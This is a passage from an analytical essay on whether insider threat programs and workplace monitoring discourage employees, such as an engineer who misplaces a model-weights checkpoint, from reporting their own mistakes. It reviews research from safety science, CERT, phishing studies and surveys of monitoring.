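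This advice is sensible, but the center offers no data showing that reports rose after any organization followed it. The other support is mostly opinion. Supervisors and employees told Wood and Marshall-Mies that they would be more willing to report if they could see how a behavior threatened national security, but admitted that they seldom reported anything except serious infractions. In a later study, PERSEREC (2019) interviewed experts who recommended clearer rules, training based on realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Some also wanted to hold people accountable for failing to report.

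After the Teixeira leak, the Air National Guard took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty, according to CBS News. A supervisor who sees an airman copying secrets onto a note may now be quicker to call security. But this evidence concerns reports about other people. An engineer deciding whether to admit her own mistake could take the discipline as a reason to speak, since silence is now riskier, or as a sign that security offices punish people who come to their attention.

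Trust is also hard to reconcile with secrecy. The center says a program's practices should be "fair and transparent", while federal agencies classify their monitoring plans. A company could partly reconcile the two by keeping its triggers secret but publishing everything that happens after a report, including who sees it, how long the company keeps it, and how many cases end with no action against the employee.

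## The case that suspicion silences people

Critics of insider threat programs argue that often only the person who made a mistake knows about it, that this person weighs the risks of reporting it, and that an insider threat program increases those risks.

Most of the argument comes from safety science, the study of how accidents happen in fields such as aviation and medicine. The argument draws mainly on the work of the psychologist James Reason; Sidney Dekker, who studies how organizations respond to accidents; and Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies teams. All three wrote about workplaces where hardly anyone means to do harm, so critics of insider threat programs have to show that the same reasoning holds in a company that must also look for thieves.

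### Mistakes that only one person knows about

*Just culture* (Dekker, 2008) describes an anesthetist who took the wrong vial from a drawer during surgery. The drawer held two vials side by side, both with yellow labels and yellow caps. One contained a drug that paralyzes the patient and the other a drug that reverses the paralysis. He meant to reverse the paralysis but gave more of the paralyzing drug. The patient was not harmed. When he told his colleagues, he found that they had made the same mistake and knew the danger, but none of them had spoken out, though a report from any one of them could have given the hospital a reason to separate the vials.

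An organization depends on staff who report their own mistakes for much of what it knows about its hazards. In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), Reason argued that people will report their errors only if they trust the organization's handling of blame. He lists several deterrents: the extra work, doubt that managers will act, a natural wish to forget the incident and, above all, fear of reprisals. Trust takes time to build and is easily lost. Reason quotes two specialists in aviation reporting, Mike O'Leary and Sheryl Chappell, who warn that disciplining a single person over a report could stop others from submitting useful ones.

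*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) examines how team members decide whether to admit errors. Someone who admits an error may look incompetent, and may suffer for it later if the people who hand out promotions, raises and projects remember it. The fear of looking incompetent also makes it easier to ignore how silence will harm the team. Psychological safety reduces that fear. Edmondson distinguishes it from permissiveness and from team spirit, since members of a close-knit team may be reluctant to disagree with each other. It can vary between teams in the same organization. One hospital nurse told Edmondson that mistakes with toxic drugs were so serious that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

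### What a program adds to the cost

The engineer would have some reason to hesitate at any company. If she reports the stray checkpoint to the storage team, they may fix it and complain to her manager. But an insider threat program can refer her to human resources or to investigators, and she could lose her access to the weights and perhaps her job. Dekker argues that threats of prosecution deter people from reporting errors without preventing the errors. That may be slightly too strong, since fear of discipline might have made the engineer check the destination. But a threat is likely to have more influence on whether she reports the mistake, because reporting is a deliberate choice and she made the mistake by accident.

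Even if nobody disciplines her, the program may keep a record. The rule for US federal agencies has been to destroy insider threat inquiry records 25 years after the inquiry closes. A draft revision, the National Archives' *GRS 4.6 Insider Threat Program Records* (2025), would change this to three years after the employee leaves, or longer if the agency needs the records. The National Archives' *GRS Status Updates* (2026) listed the change for issue in July 2026. Members of the National Insider Threat Task Force had asked for it so that programs could keep inquiry records for as long as a person works at the agency and spot repeated behavior. The National Archives acknowledges that these records "do not necessarily document actual threats". If the engineer's company copied the new rule, it would keep her file for her whole career there, and a second stray transfer five years later might look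 like a pattern.

The file would also associate the engineer with serious crimes, because the draft's examples of insider threats include espionage and terrorism. This would add to the damage to her image that Edmondson describes. Colleagues readily forgive carelessness because they have all been careless themselves, but few have been suspected of spying. According to CERT's own guide, an allegation of insider activity never quite goes away, and the engineer would raise the suspicion herself by reporting her mistake.

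She might want to talk to someone before deciding, as the anesthetist did. Suppose she asks the colleague at the next desk whether he has ever sent a checkpoint to the wrong place. If they work somewhere with security clearances, he may have a duty to report what she tells him. The U.S. Army's *Army Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* requires staff to report certain activities, both their own and those they know of in others. ClearanceJobs (2021), a careers site for people with clearances, calls the duty to report counterintelligence concerns about other clearance holders the "nark rule". An accidental copy might not fall under either duty, but she and her colleague may not be sure of that. Asking her manager is no safer if the company expects managers to pass such things on. A company without cleared staff can avoid this problem by not imposing a similar duty,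 or by stating clearly that the duty does not cover honest mistakes.

The engineer also cannot tell who will read her report. She may trust the storage team completely and still worry that her message will reach an analyst, and then the FBI. After a pipeline explosion near Bellingham, Washington, killed three people in 1999, federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation alongside the safety investigation. Several employees of the pipeline company invoked their right against self-incrimination and would not talk to the police or the safety investigators. David Marx, an aircraft engineer with a law degree whom Reason quotes, complained that airlines had so many amnesty programs that an employee "needs to be a lawyer" to know whether it is safe to come forward.

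Staff who are unsure who will see a record of their work may also try to avoid being recorded. In 1995 an airliner crashed near Palmerston North in New Zealand, killing four people. Accident investigators gave the cockpit voice recording to prosecutors, who charged the pilots with manslaughter. Other pilots sued to stop the police from using such recordings and lost. According to Dekker, pilots soon began disabling the recorders on their flights. New Zealand later changed its law to restrict the use of such recordings. Engineers at an AI company would find it hard to switch off its logs, but they could move their conversations to private phones.

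### Who draws the line

James Reason wants everyone in a just culture to know the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior, and he would not forgive everything. He later called building such a culture "an essential early step" toward safety (Reason, 2000).

Dekker thinks this advice misses the harder problem. Someone has to draw the line between honest error and negligence after the event, and where it falls depends on who draws it. The usual definition of negligence refers to "reasonable" care and a "normal" standard, and somebody has to decide what is reasonable and normal. A 2003 European Union directive, for example, told states not to prosecute people who file incident reports except in cases of gross negligence. But the state, through its courts, also decides what gross negligence is, so a person deciding whether to report has to guess what a court will think.

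The people who judge an act also choose how to describe it. Dekker discusses a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after the surgeon's operations. Prosecutors charged the surgeon with manslaughter. People could equally have asked how the country checks surgeons who arrive from abroad, why nobody tests surgeons regularly as airlines test pilots, or why the hospital provided medical students as assistants instead of junior doctors. These explanations could all be true at once, but they lead to different remedies, and a conviction does not fix the shortage of assistants.

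The storage team would probably attribute the engineer's transfer to an old setting that nobody had updated, and her manager might attribute it to her working too late. Insider threat analysts, who look for anomalies, would see a large, out-of-bounds transfer at midnight. If the analysts classify the event, the company is more likely to restrict her access and less likely to check other machines for the same setting.

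Analysts may also be badly placed to judge what is normal. Whether a careful engineer would have checked the destination depends on how her team works, and her teammates know this better than the security staff do. Dekker therefore wants people who do the same job to take part in the decision. The security team may also have a conflict of interest. If it was responsible for the boundary that failed to block the copy and is under pressure to explain the lapse, it could find it convenient to call the engineer negligent. Dekker sees a similar conflict when a country puts its prosecutor inside the aviation regulator, because the regulator may prefer blaming a pilot to admitting its own poor oversight.

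Security staff might promise an engineer that honest people have nothing to worry about. *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter from a later edition of Dekker's book on just culture, describes a hypothetical prosecutor who gives the same assurance and claims to know negligence when he sees it. Dekker asks whether he or anybody else really does. The engineer can be sure of her own honesty and still doubt that a stranger will recognize it. For this reason, Dekker expects doubts about who judges negligence to outweigh any guidance on what counts as negligence.

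The argument is more convincing for negligence than for theft. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the engineer was careless, but whether she meant to steal the weights is a fact that doesn't depend on who judges her. Dekker replies that intent is hard to prove. That is true, but it is a problem of evidence, and security analysts may have evidence that her teammates lack, such as signs that an outsider was using her password. Teammates might also protect a friend. These are reasons to let security staff decide whether a theft may have taken place, but not whether an honest mistake was excusable.

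### Reasons for doubt, and the critics' replies

The anesthetists kept quiet about the yellow vials although no insider threat program was involved. People hide mistakes because they are embarrassed or busy, or because they expect nothing to change, and they would still do so if a company stopped all its monitoring. Critics of these programs can answer that losing reports does the most harm at a company that already gets few. But the objection still weakens their case somewhat, because fear may not be the main problem to fix.

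Dekker and T. Laursen found some evidence of this when they followed an unnamed organization of 1,400 people for two years (*From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare, 2007). The organization stopped making staff report incidents to their line managers and let them report to a confidential safety team of fellow operators instead. Reports increased, but staff said in interviews that this was mainly because they could now make a difference, and less because they no longer feared punishment. If so, the engineer's company might gain more by fixing the old setting quickly and telling her it had done so than by cutting back its monitoring.

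Supporters of close monitoring also worry that thieves will exploit leniency. An employee could copy the weights to an outside location, wait until a buyer had downloaded them, and then report the copying as a mistake. Reason's answer is that a just culture is not an amnesty. Staff would not find a blanket amnesty credible, because they usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules. The US aviation reporting scheme, for example, waives penalties only for inadvertent violations that involve no crime or accident, and only if the pilot reports within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. Reason estimates from experience that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts are blameless, so a company that treats every report as a possible crime will mostly investigate innocent people.

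These limits do not entirely solve the problem for model weights, because the harm from one successful lie could outweigh the benefit of many honest reports. Even if the company had promised not to punish the engineer for her mistake, it would still have to check her story, and that inquiry is part of what she fears.

The hardest objection for the critics to answer is that monitoring may encourage people to confess. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* adds self-reporting to an economic model in which the authorities catch offenders only some of the time. A much simpler calculation shows how monitoring might encourage the engineer to report. Let R be the harm she expects if she reports, S the harm she expects if she keeps quiet and the company finds the copy, and p the chance that the company finds it. If she thinks only of herself, she will report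 when R is less than p × S.

Suppose an employee has made a mistake, and the harm she expects is 10 if she reports it (R) and 50 if she is caught hiding it (S). With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected harm from silence is 5, so she stays silent. If the company installs better logs and the chance rises to 50 percent, the expected harm from silence is 25, so she reports. But if the same program also makes reporting more frightening and R rises to 30, she stays silent again. If the program also punishes concealment more severely and S rises to 80, the expected harm from silence is 40, and she reports. Monitoring can therefore lead her to report or to stay silent, and the company has most control over R.

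Research on businesses gives the objection some support. A Stanford Social Innovation Review article on work by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel concludes that regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists" make firms keep their promises to police themselves. However, a firm has lawyers to advise it and, unlike an employee who admits a mistake, does not have to face colleagues.

Critics can also reply that people who confess because they expect to be caught may not say much. Before the change at the organization that Dekker and Laursen studied, staff reported readily because they knew others would otherwise expose them. They admitted an error, accepted a reprimand and got the matter over with. One employee said, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", and added that the line manager had encouraged this. The engineer could likewise report only that she typed the command carelessly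 and will be more careful in future. She might leave out the old setting if her teammates have it too and she does not want analysts going through their machines. The company would then recover the checkpoint but not fix the cause of the accident.

This evidence comes from interviews at a single organization, where the researchers worked closely with the new safety team and the staff feared their managers rather than a security office. Reason also describes workplaces where people were closely observed and still candid. On a US Navy aircraft carrier, errors led to immediate investigations known as "hot washups", yet the crew's way of working encouraged people to report them. British Airways scanned its flight recorders for unsafe events but kept the crews' names from management. The engineer might accept a detailed log of her transfers if its readers ran the storage system, but object to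 the same log if they were looking for a spy.

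## The case for support alongside monitoring

Supporters of positive deterrence, which means lowering insider risk through fair treatment and support, accept monitoring but think too much of it can turn employees against the company. Much of the work behind this view comes from CERT, which also advises employers to watch for odd hours and money troubles. Some people outside CERT have made similar arguments. *Addressing the people factor in insider threats*, a 2016 opinion article in Federal Times, described insider threats as much more a problem of people than of technology.

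### How a program can backfire

The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) warns that an insider threat program can damage an organization's performance and worsen the threat. Employees may come to see the program's staff as opponents who "are trying to catch us doing something bad". They may then hide what they do, learn from the program's responses how to avoid its attention, and stop reporting colleagues' worrying behavior, although the program depends on those reports. Whistleblowers may also keep quiet if they doubt the organization will treat them fairly, even when it has proper procedures for them.

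Other pitfalls concern the people who run or use the program. Someone could use the program to accuse an innocent colleague or cover up their own wrongdoing, and managers could use its monitoring tools to judge productivity. Program staff may accidentally disclose confidential information. An investigation can harm the career of someone who is later cleared. Senior managers may lose interest because there are too many false alarms, or because nothing ever happens and the money seems wasted. The 2018 guide adds that programs may exaggerate the threat to win support, taking resources from more important work. Gardner and colleagues repeated most of the list in the 2021 edition but left out the warning about exaggeration.

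The list includes employees who fail to report their colleagues, but not those who fail to report their own mistakes. Its closest match to the case of the engineer with the stray checkpoint is the warning that staff may hide their behavior.

The list goes back to Carnegie Mellon University's *Effective Insider Threat Programs*, a 2015 paper by Andrew Moore and other CERT researchers. Three years later, the CERT National Insider Threat Center still called this work a preliminary investigation and advised organizations to consider the pitfalls "until empirical evidence is available". Gardner and colleagues dropped that phrase but referred readers to the same 2015 paper for more detail. The pitfalls are therefore warnings from people who study these programs closely, and nobody has shown how often the pitfalls occur.

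### Why support might prevent harm

CERT's main study of the alternative, *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016), examines three things that might tie an employee's interests to an employer's: engagement with the job, connectedness with co-workers, and perceived organizational support. The last is the extent to which employees believe that their organization values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly.

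The reasoning relies on reciprocity, people's tendency to repay good treatment with loyalty and bad treatment with misbehavior. An employee whose manager gives her time off to look after a sick parent may feel that she owes the company something. CERT's salesman, who took customer records after a pay cut, would be an example of someone repaying bad treatment. Moore and colleagues therefore recommend fair pay and appraisals, clear explanations of decisions, grievance procedures, confidential counseling, and limits on how many projects one person handles at once.

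The researchers first examined three cases in which disgruntled insiders had deliberately done harm. Using public sources, they rated each insider's engagement, connectedness and perceived support from −2 to +2 at an early, middle and late stage of the case. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and connectedness in one. All three measures tended to fall over time. The researchers were surprised that someone could stay fairly engaged in a job, or on fairly good terms with colleagues, while betraying the organization.

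Moore and colleagues say that three cases are too few to support general conclusions, and they used the results mainly to decide what to study next. The ratings are also limited because the researchers picked disgruntled insiders, who were likely to feel unsupported anyway. They did not compare these insiders with employees who felt just as unsupported but did nothing wrong.

### A survey of 23 organizations

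In August 2016 the researchers surveyed members of the Open Source Insider Threat group, who share information about running these programs. One person answered for each organization. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017), a presentation of the results, reports usable responses from 23 of about 90 organizations.

The survey combined an established 36-question measure of perceived organizational support, a 20-question measure of fairness at work, and new questions about how often employees used computers for theft or sabotage. Respondents estimated how supported and fairly treated the typical employee felt, and how often misbehavior occurred across the organization, rather than describing their own feelings or conduct.

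Organizations with higher estimates of support had lower estimates of misbehavior. Moore and colleagues fitted a line to the answers using Deming regression, which allows for errors in both measurements. An extra point of support on a five-point scale was associated with about 1.04 points less misbehavior, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.41 to 2.71. An extra point of fairness was associated with 0.35 points less, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.78. Both results were statistically significant, but the intervals overlap, so the survey is weak evidence that general support matters more than fairness.

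The figures are less precise than they look. Only about five of the 23 respondents answered every question, and 65 percent gave no usable answer about one kind of misbehavior, plagiarizing a co-worker. The researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Each respondent also rated both support and misbehavior, so managers with a gloomy view of the workplace might have rated support too low and misbehavior too high, which alone could produce a link between the two.

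Moore and colleagues reasonably chose not to ask employees directly about their own transgressions. They expected people to be unwilling to answer honestly, partly because some answers could lead to investigation and punishment. The engineer has much the same worry about her checkpoint. Because the survey did not ask people to report their own transgressions, its results cannot show whether support makes people more willing to admit what they have done.

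The researchers also acknowledge that they recruited through a professional network instead of sampling at random, so the results may not hold for other organizations. They say it would take more research to show that feeling supported causes people to behave better. Bad behavior could instead make staff feel less supported, for example if a company brings in strict rules after several thefts.

### What the simulation assumed

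Moore and colleagues also built a computer simulation of an organization with about 1,000 employees. Using a federal staff survey, they assumed that 55 percent were satisfied and 45 percent dissatisfied. They treated 18 percent as disgruntled, based on a Gallup estimate of how many employees are "actively disengaged". Each month 10 percent of satisfied employees became dissatisfied, and some dissatisfied employees became satisfied again. Each year 0.2 percent of disgruntled employees attacked the organization. With about 150 disgruntled employees at any time, this came to 0.3 attacks a year, or six in 20 years.

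The researchers then made the simulated employees 50 percent less likely to become dissatisfied and 50 percent more likely to recover. The number of attacks over 20 years fell by half, to about three. This result follows largely from the simulation's design. Every simulated attacker first becomes dissatisfied and then disgruntled, so anything that reduces dissatisfaction will also reduce attacks. The simulation leaves out contented employees who steal for money or because criminals have kidnapped their families. It also leaves out monitoring, so it does not support the claim that too much monitoring makes the threat worse.

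The same improvement cut the yearly cost of misbehavior by 25 percent. The researchers assumed that a satisfied employee does something minor but counterproductive once every two months and a dissatisfied one does so twice a month, at a cost of $500 each time. They put the cost of a serious attack at $1 million. Attacks would then cost an average of $300,000 a year and minor misbehavior several million, so most of the saving would come from reducing minor misbehavior. That may be a good reason for a company to treat its staff well, but it is little evidence about whether doing so prevents the theft of model weights.

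Moore and colleagues call their assumptions "simple (but arguable)". They varied the size of the improvement and the rate of attacks, and the benefit depended heavily on both. The simulation shows how small changes in morale could add up over 20 years if the theory is right, but it is not separate evidence for the theory.

### Later work on positive deterrence

CERT's 2018 guide included positive incentives among its recommended practices, and Gardner and colleagues kept them in the 2021 edition. That edition also reports a survey of insider risk practitioners by CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute. The practitioners were significantly concerned that controls such as monitoring and punishment could infringe employees' rights, reduce productivity, undermine trust and drive good people away. People who run these programs have little reason to exaggerate their drawbacks,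 but a survey of concerns does not establish how often the harm happens.

Gardner and colleagues argue that support can also make monitoring more acceptable, because employees who trust their employer are more likely to see its controls as legitimate. They suggest, without giving a formula, that workplaces that depend on creativity may need more support relative to control, especially if competitors want to hire their staff, while more regimented workplaces may do well with mostly rules and sanctions. An AI company has reasons to use both support and control, because it needs inventive researchers whom its rivals would like to hire, and those researchers must follow strict rules about where they put model weights.

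A company that builds its program from existing security standards may never consider positive incentives. Gardner and colleagues compare their practices with nine sets of standards and guidelines. They list a match for positive incentives in only two, the federal minimum standards and CERT's own model for managing resilience.

*Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives*, a 2017 paper on the simulation, describes plans to extend the work as the researchers gained experience piloting the practices in the field. There appears to be no published field test from 2025 or 2026 that compares insider incidents or self-reports with and without these practices.

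### Whether supported staff admit mistakes

The engineer copied the checkpoint to the wrong place because she was trying to finish a test, not because she was disgruntled. Making her happier at work might reduce the already small chance that she would ever steal the weights, but whether she would report an accident is a separate question. Moore and colleagues measured only misbehavior, and they state that their research did not consider unintentional threats.

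Feeling supported could even make an employee more reluctant to report a mistake. If her manager has praised her work and promised her a promotion, she has more to lose by looking careless. She also can't tell from a generous leave policy how an analyst will interpret a midnight transfer.

Supporters of positive deterrence can reply that reciprocity should encourage helpful acts as well as discourage harmful ones. An employee who reports a mistake nobody else has noticed is helping the company at some risk to herself. Earlier research that Moore and colleagues cite found a strong correlation between perceived support and commitment to the organization, and a committed engineer might care more about recovering the checkpoint than about her own embarrassment. This is plausible, but a committed employee may still hide a mistake, and Moore and colleagues present no data on self-reports.

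The way a company conducts its inquiries is a better answer. Gardner and colleagues recommend that investigators look for evidence against their suspicions as well as for them. In the engineer's case, an investigator would check the dated settings file before concluding that the transfer looked like theft. If her colleagues saw the company do this and then close the matter without punishing her, they would have a specific reason to expect fair treatment after their own mistakes, where a general sense that the company cares about them might not be enough.

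Support can also become another way of monitoring staff under suspicion. A program that treats disgruntlement as a step toward an attack has a reason to look for disgruntled people, and CERT's guide recommends closer monitoring of employees with a personnel issue. Someone with a grievance might decide it is safer not to file it. People may also avoid the counseling that Moore and colleagues recommend if the insider threat program can obtain the counselor's records. An employer that wants staff to use its help would have to limit the information the program can get from it, and accept that the program may occasionally miss a warning sign.

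A company could test whether support increases self-reporting by introducing the new practices in some teams before others. For each group of teams, it could then calculate the share of logged mistakes that the person responsible had already reported. This would be better than counting self-reports, which could fall because people were making fewer mistakes. If the logs showed 40 misplaced files in each group, and staff had reported 10 of them in one group and 20 in the other, the second group's reporting rate would be twice as high, at least for mistakes that leave a trace. The company would need to keep some logs to make this comparison, which gives critics of monitoring a reason to want them too.

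## Does being watched reduce reporting?

No published study appears to have counted employees' reports of their own mistakes before and after an organization introduced an insider threat program, or compared organizations with and without one. Critics who think these programs silence honest staff and supporters who think monitoring encourages confession therefore both rely on evidence from other settings.

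The closest study is about employees reporting insider threat incidents rather than their own mistakes. *Economic Espionage*, from MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the US government, examines why some employees report these incidents and others do not. The researchers estimated that employees reported no more than 39 percent of incidents. They also found statistical differences in attitudes, intentions and behavior between employees who reported and those who did not. They used the results to examine common explanations for silence, such as fear of retaliation, worries about anonymity, and expectations about how security staff would respond.

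The estimate suggests that organizations never hear about most incidents, but it does not show that insider threat programs are the reason. Showing that would require a comparison with the reporting rate at similar workplaces without a program, which might be even lower.

### Drug errors in eight hospital units

The best-known evidence that fear leads staff to hide mistakes comes from a study of hospital drug errors that Amy Edmondson published in 1996. Trained investigators measured the error rates, and Edmondson compared them with what staff thought of their unit and its nurse manager. According to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of the study, detected error rates across eight units were higher where staff rated their manager and unit more highly, although Edmondson had expected well-run units to have fewer errors.

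Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness may matter more. Suppose staff in one hospital unit make 50 errors and disclose 20 percent, while staff in another make 30 and disclose 60 percent. The hospital would hear about 10 errors from the first unit and 18 from the second, so the unit with fewer errors would appear to have made almost twice as many. A company that judged its insider threat program by the number of self-reports could misread them in the same way.

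According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and a nurse who had made an error recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson told the magazine that these differences were specific to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than hospital-wide. If the same is true at an AI company, one insider threat program could stop staff on some teams from reporting their mistakes and have little effect on other teams.

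Eight units are a small sample, and staff under some of the well-liked managers may really have made more errors. The study is also better evidence about managers than about monitoring, because investigators visited every unit and read patients' records. Some nurses were still far more open than others, which supports the critics' view that people hide errors when they fear blame. But the study also suggests that people can be candid while their mistakes are being counted, at least when the counting is done by researchers with no power to discipline them.

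### Clicking on the wrong link

Research on phishing, in which an attacker sends a message to trick someone into giving away information or access, comes closer to the engineer's situation. An employee who clicks on a bad link has made a security mistake and may be the only person who knows.

In *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, Distler (2023) watched 14 employees of a European university at work in their own offices. They knew Distler was observing them, but not that the study was about phishing. During the session, each received a fake email that used their professor's name. None of those who fell for it told anyone.

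Fear of insider threat investigators does not easily explain their silence. The university regularly sent staff simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicked was just taken to a page explaining the warning signs. The study had only 14 volunteers and no comparison group, so it cannot show how common such silence is or what causes it. Some participants may also not have reported because they did not realize they had been fooled. Still, the study suggests that people can keep a mistake to themselves even when the usual consequence is a short lesson.

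In a survey of security awareness professionals led by John Blythe of CybSafe, 42 percent of organizations took disciplinary action over security errors by staff, according to SoS-VO's *4 in 10 Organizations Punish Staff For Cybersecurity Errors*. Among UK businesses, 63 percent informed the employee's line manager, 33 percent reduced the employee's access, and 15 percent named and shamed employees.

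Punishment can make people more careful. CREST, a British research center that studies security threats, describes a laboratory experiment that compared three responses to clicking on a simulated phishing link: a brief training message, a compulsory training course, and the loss of a performance payment. All three significantly reduced the number of people who fell for phishing, but only the brief message did so without side effects. Losing the payment made participants more anxious and increased their mental workload, and they considered it less fair. The compulsory course had the same drawbacks and also made people worse at their main task.

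The experiment did not test whether punishment reduces reporting. CREST notes that critics of phishing tests had made this claim, and that some of their assertions "have not been directly tested". CREST's *Phishing your staff* is more definite, telling employers that people are "unlikely to report quickly – if at all – when they fear punishment". That may well be true, and the anxiety in the experiment is consistent with it, but anxious people could also report sooner to get it over with.

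Outside the laboratory, it is less clear that punishment makes people careful. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review of earlier research, describes mixed findings on whether punishment deters people from breaking security rules. It also warns that staff knowingly break rules that slow their work. If punishment prevents few mistakes, its benefit to an employer is less likely to outweigh any loss of reports.

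Public humiliation may do more damage than a formal penalty. For *Shame in Cyber Security*, Renaud, Searle and Dupuis asked people who had accidentally triggered a security incident about their experience. *Why companies shouldn't shame employees* (Renaud, 2021) says that employees whose organizations shame them often withdraw or become angry. Employees who withdraw seem less likely to report their next mistake, but that is an inference from how people said they reacted. Renaud did not follow them to see whether they reported later mistakes.

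Security staff can also lose goodwill without punishing anyone. Ryan Wright of the University of Virginia told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that a large field experiment found phishing tests can make employees feel betrayed and see cybersecurity as "an agent of harm". An engineer who feels that way might hesitate to report a mistake to the security team.

### Results that point the other way

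Some recent evidence is less favorable to the critics. In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues (2025) asked 793 people to imagine reviewing a draft phishing test for their company. The experiment varied whether employees had consented to the test, whether the fake email promised money, and what would happen to anyone who clicked. Participants found the test less acceptable if clicking led to a mandatory interview or dismissal.

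Schwab and colleagues also asked participants how likely they would be to click on the link knowing it was a test. Earlier researchers had suggested that employees might do this in protest. Neither harsh consequences nor the lack of consent had a statistically significant effect on the answers. So people can object to a security measure without planning to undermine it, although their answers about an imaginary company may differ from what they would do at their own.

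The experiment did not cover reporting, but its result for interviews is relevant because an insider threat inquiry may include one. A company might consider an interview a mild, neutral step while its staff consider it a penalty.

Another study suggests that confusion may prevent more reports than fear does. *When technology is not enough* (2025) describes a trial of a security culture assessment at an industrial company where safety is critical. Most employees interviewed said they would feel comfortable and safe reporting a security incident, particularly a phishing email, and most knew about the "report phishing" button in Microsoft Outlook. But most were unsure what was worth reporting or how to report anything other than phishing, and had never made a report except with the button. Some wanted clearer guidance on what to report and where.

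These employees may have felt safe because they were thinking of emails that strangers had sent them. Reporting a suspicious message takes no courage and may even make the person look alert. Admitting to a misplaced checkpoint is harder. Still, the interviews suggest that fear doesn't explain every missing report. If the engineer's company has no obvious place to report a stray copy, she might not report it even if she trusts everyone who would read the report.

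### Scientists under investigation

Unlike most people in the phishing studies, scientists of Chinese descent in the United States had reason to think someone would take them for spies. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against national security threats from China that focused on intellectual property and ran until 2022. That same year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began asking universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign support on their grants. As with the engineer's log, an omission on a form looks the same whether the scientist forgot or lied.

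Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022). Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. The researchers asked 445 of the scientists avoiding grants why, and 84 percent said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms. SCCEI, a Stanford center that studies China's economy, reports that 61 percent of those surveyed had considered leaving the United States, and that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began.

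Of all the evidence on suspicion, this survey comes closest to supporting the critics' main fear, that honest people will expect investigators to treat an error as a crime. But the scientists were avoiding forms on which they might make an error, and did not say they were hiding errors they had made. An engineer with the same fear might turn down work that involves model weights, or move to another company. Some security staff would welcome having fewer people handle the weights, but the company could lose the people who know best how to handle them safely.

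The percentages are probably too high for the whole population. Xie and colleagues did not survey a random sample, and they warn that the results may be biased upward, which would happen if frightened scientists were more likely to respond. The scientists also faced possible prosecution and had reason to think investigators were singling them out for their ancestry. A company that applies the same rules to all its staff, and cannot imprison them, may cause less fear.

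*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured scientists' behavior rather than relying on their own accounts. It compared how output changed after the NIH investigations began for two groups of US life scientists: 35,140 who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally.

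The scientists with ties to China published 2.1 percent fewer papers in the main medical database than they would have had they followed the other group's trend. Citations of their papers fell by about 10 percent. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger for those of Asian heritage.

Few of them had been under investigation themselves. The cases publicly disclosed by July 2021 involved 214 scientists, less than 1 percent of the group with ties to China even if all 214 belonged to it. A small number of inquiries may therefore change the behavior of many people who only hear about them. Critics expect this to happen when an engineer's colleagues learn that she is under suspicion.

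But fear explains only part of the decline. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, who also described losing NIH funding and finding it harder to recruit students and collaborators from China. Both problems would reduce a laboratory's output even if nobody was afraid. Several of the scientists did say they were less willing to start new projects with colleagues in China, which is a chilling effect in the usual sense. But those projects are permitted research, and a scientist who avoids them might still correct an error on an old form.

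### What ordinary monitoring does

A much larger body of research covers electronic monitoring at work, such as software that counts keystrokes or records calls. Two meta-analyses pool many of these studies to estimate average effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), a working version of research the same team published in 2022, used 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) used 70 samples.

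Both teams express their results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A value near zero means monitored and unmonitored employees hardly differ. The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
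| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Sense that privacy has been invaded | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | — |
| Counterproductive behavior | — | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

Neither team looked at whether people admitted their mistakes. Both agree that monitoring is associated with slightly more stress and has little or no overall effect on performance, but they disagree about job satisfaction. Much of the field research took place in call centers, where employers monitor the speed and quality of standardized work. An engineer doing complicated work for an employer worried about theft may respond differently to monitoring.

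The reason for the monitoring also seems to matter. Ravid and colleagues found that staff had worse attitudes when employers monitored them to judge performance or prevent losses, with a correlation of −0.20. When the purpose was administration or safety, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.05, but that figure comes from only three samples with 771 people. An insider threat program could belong in either category, since it is meant both to prevent losses and to protect the organization from harm. Monitored staff had higher stress in every category the researchers could test.

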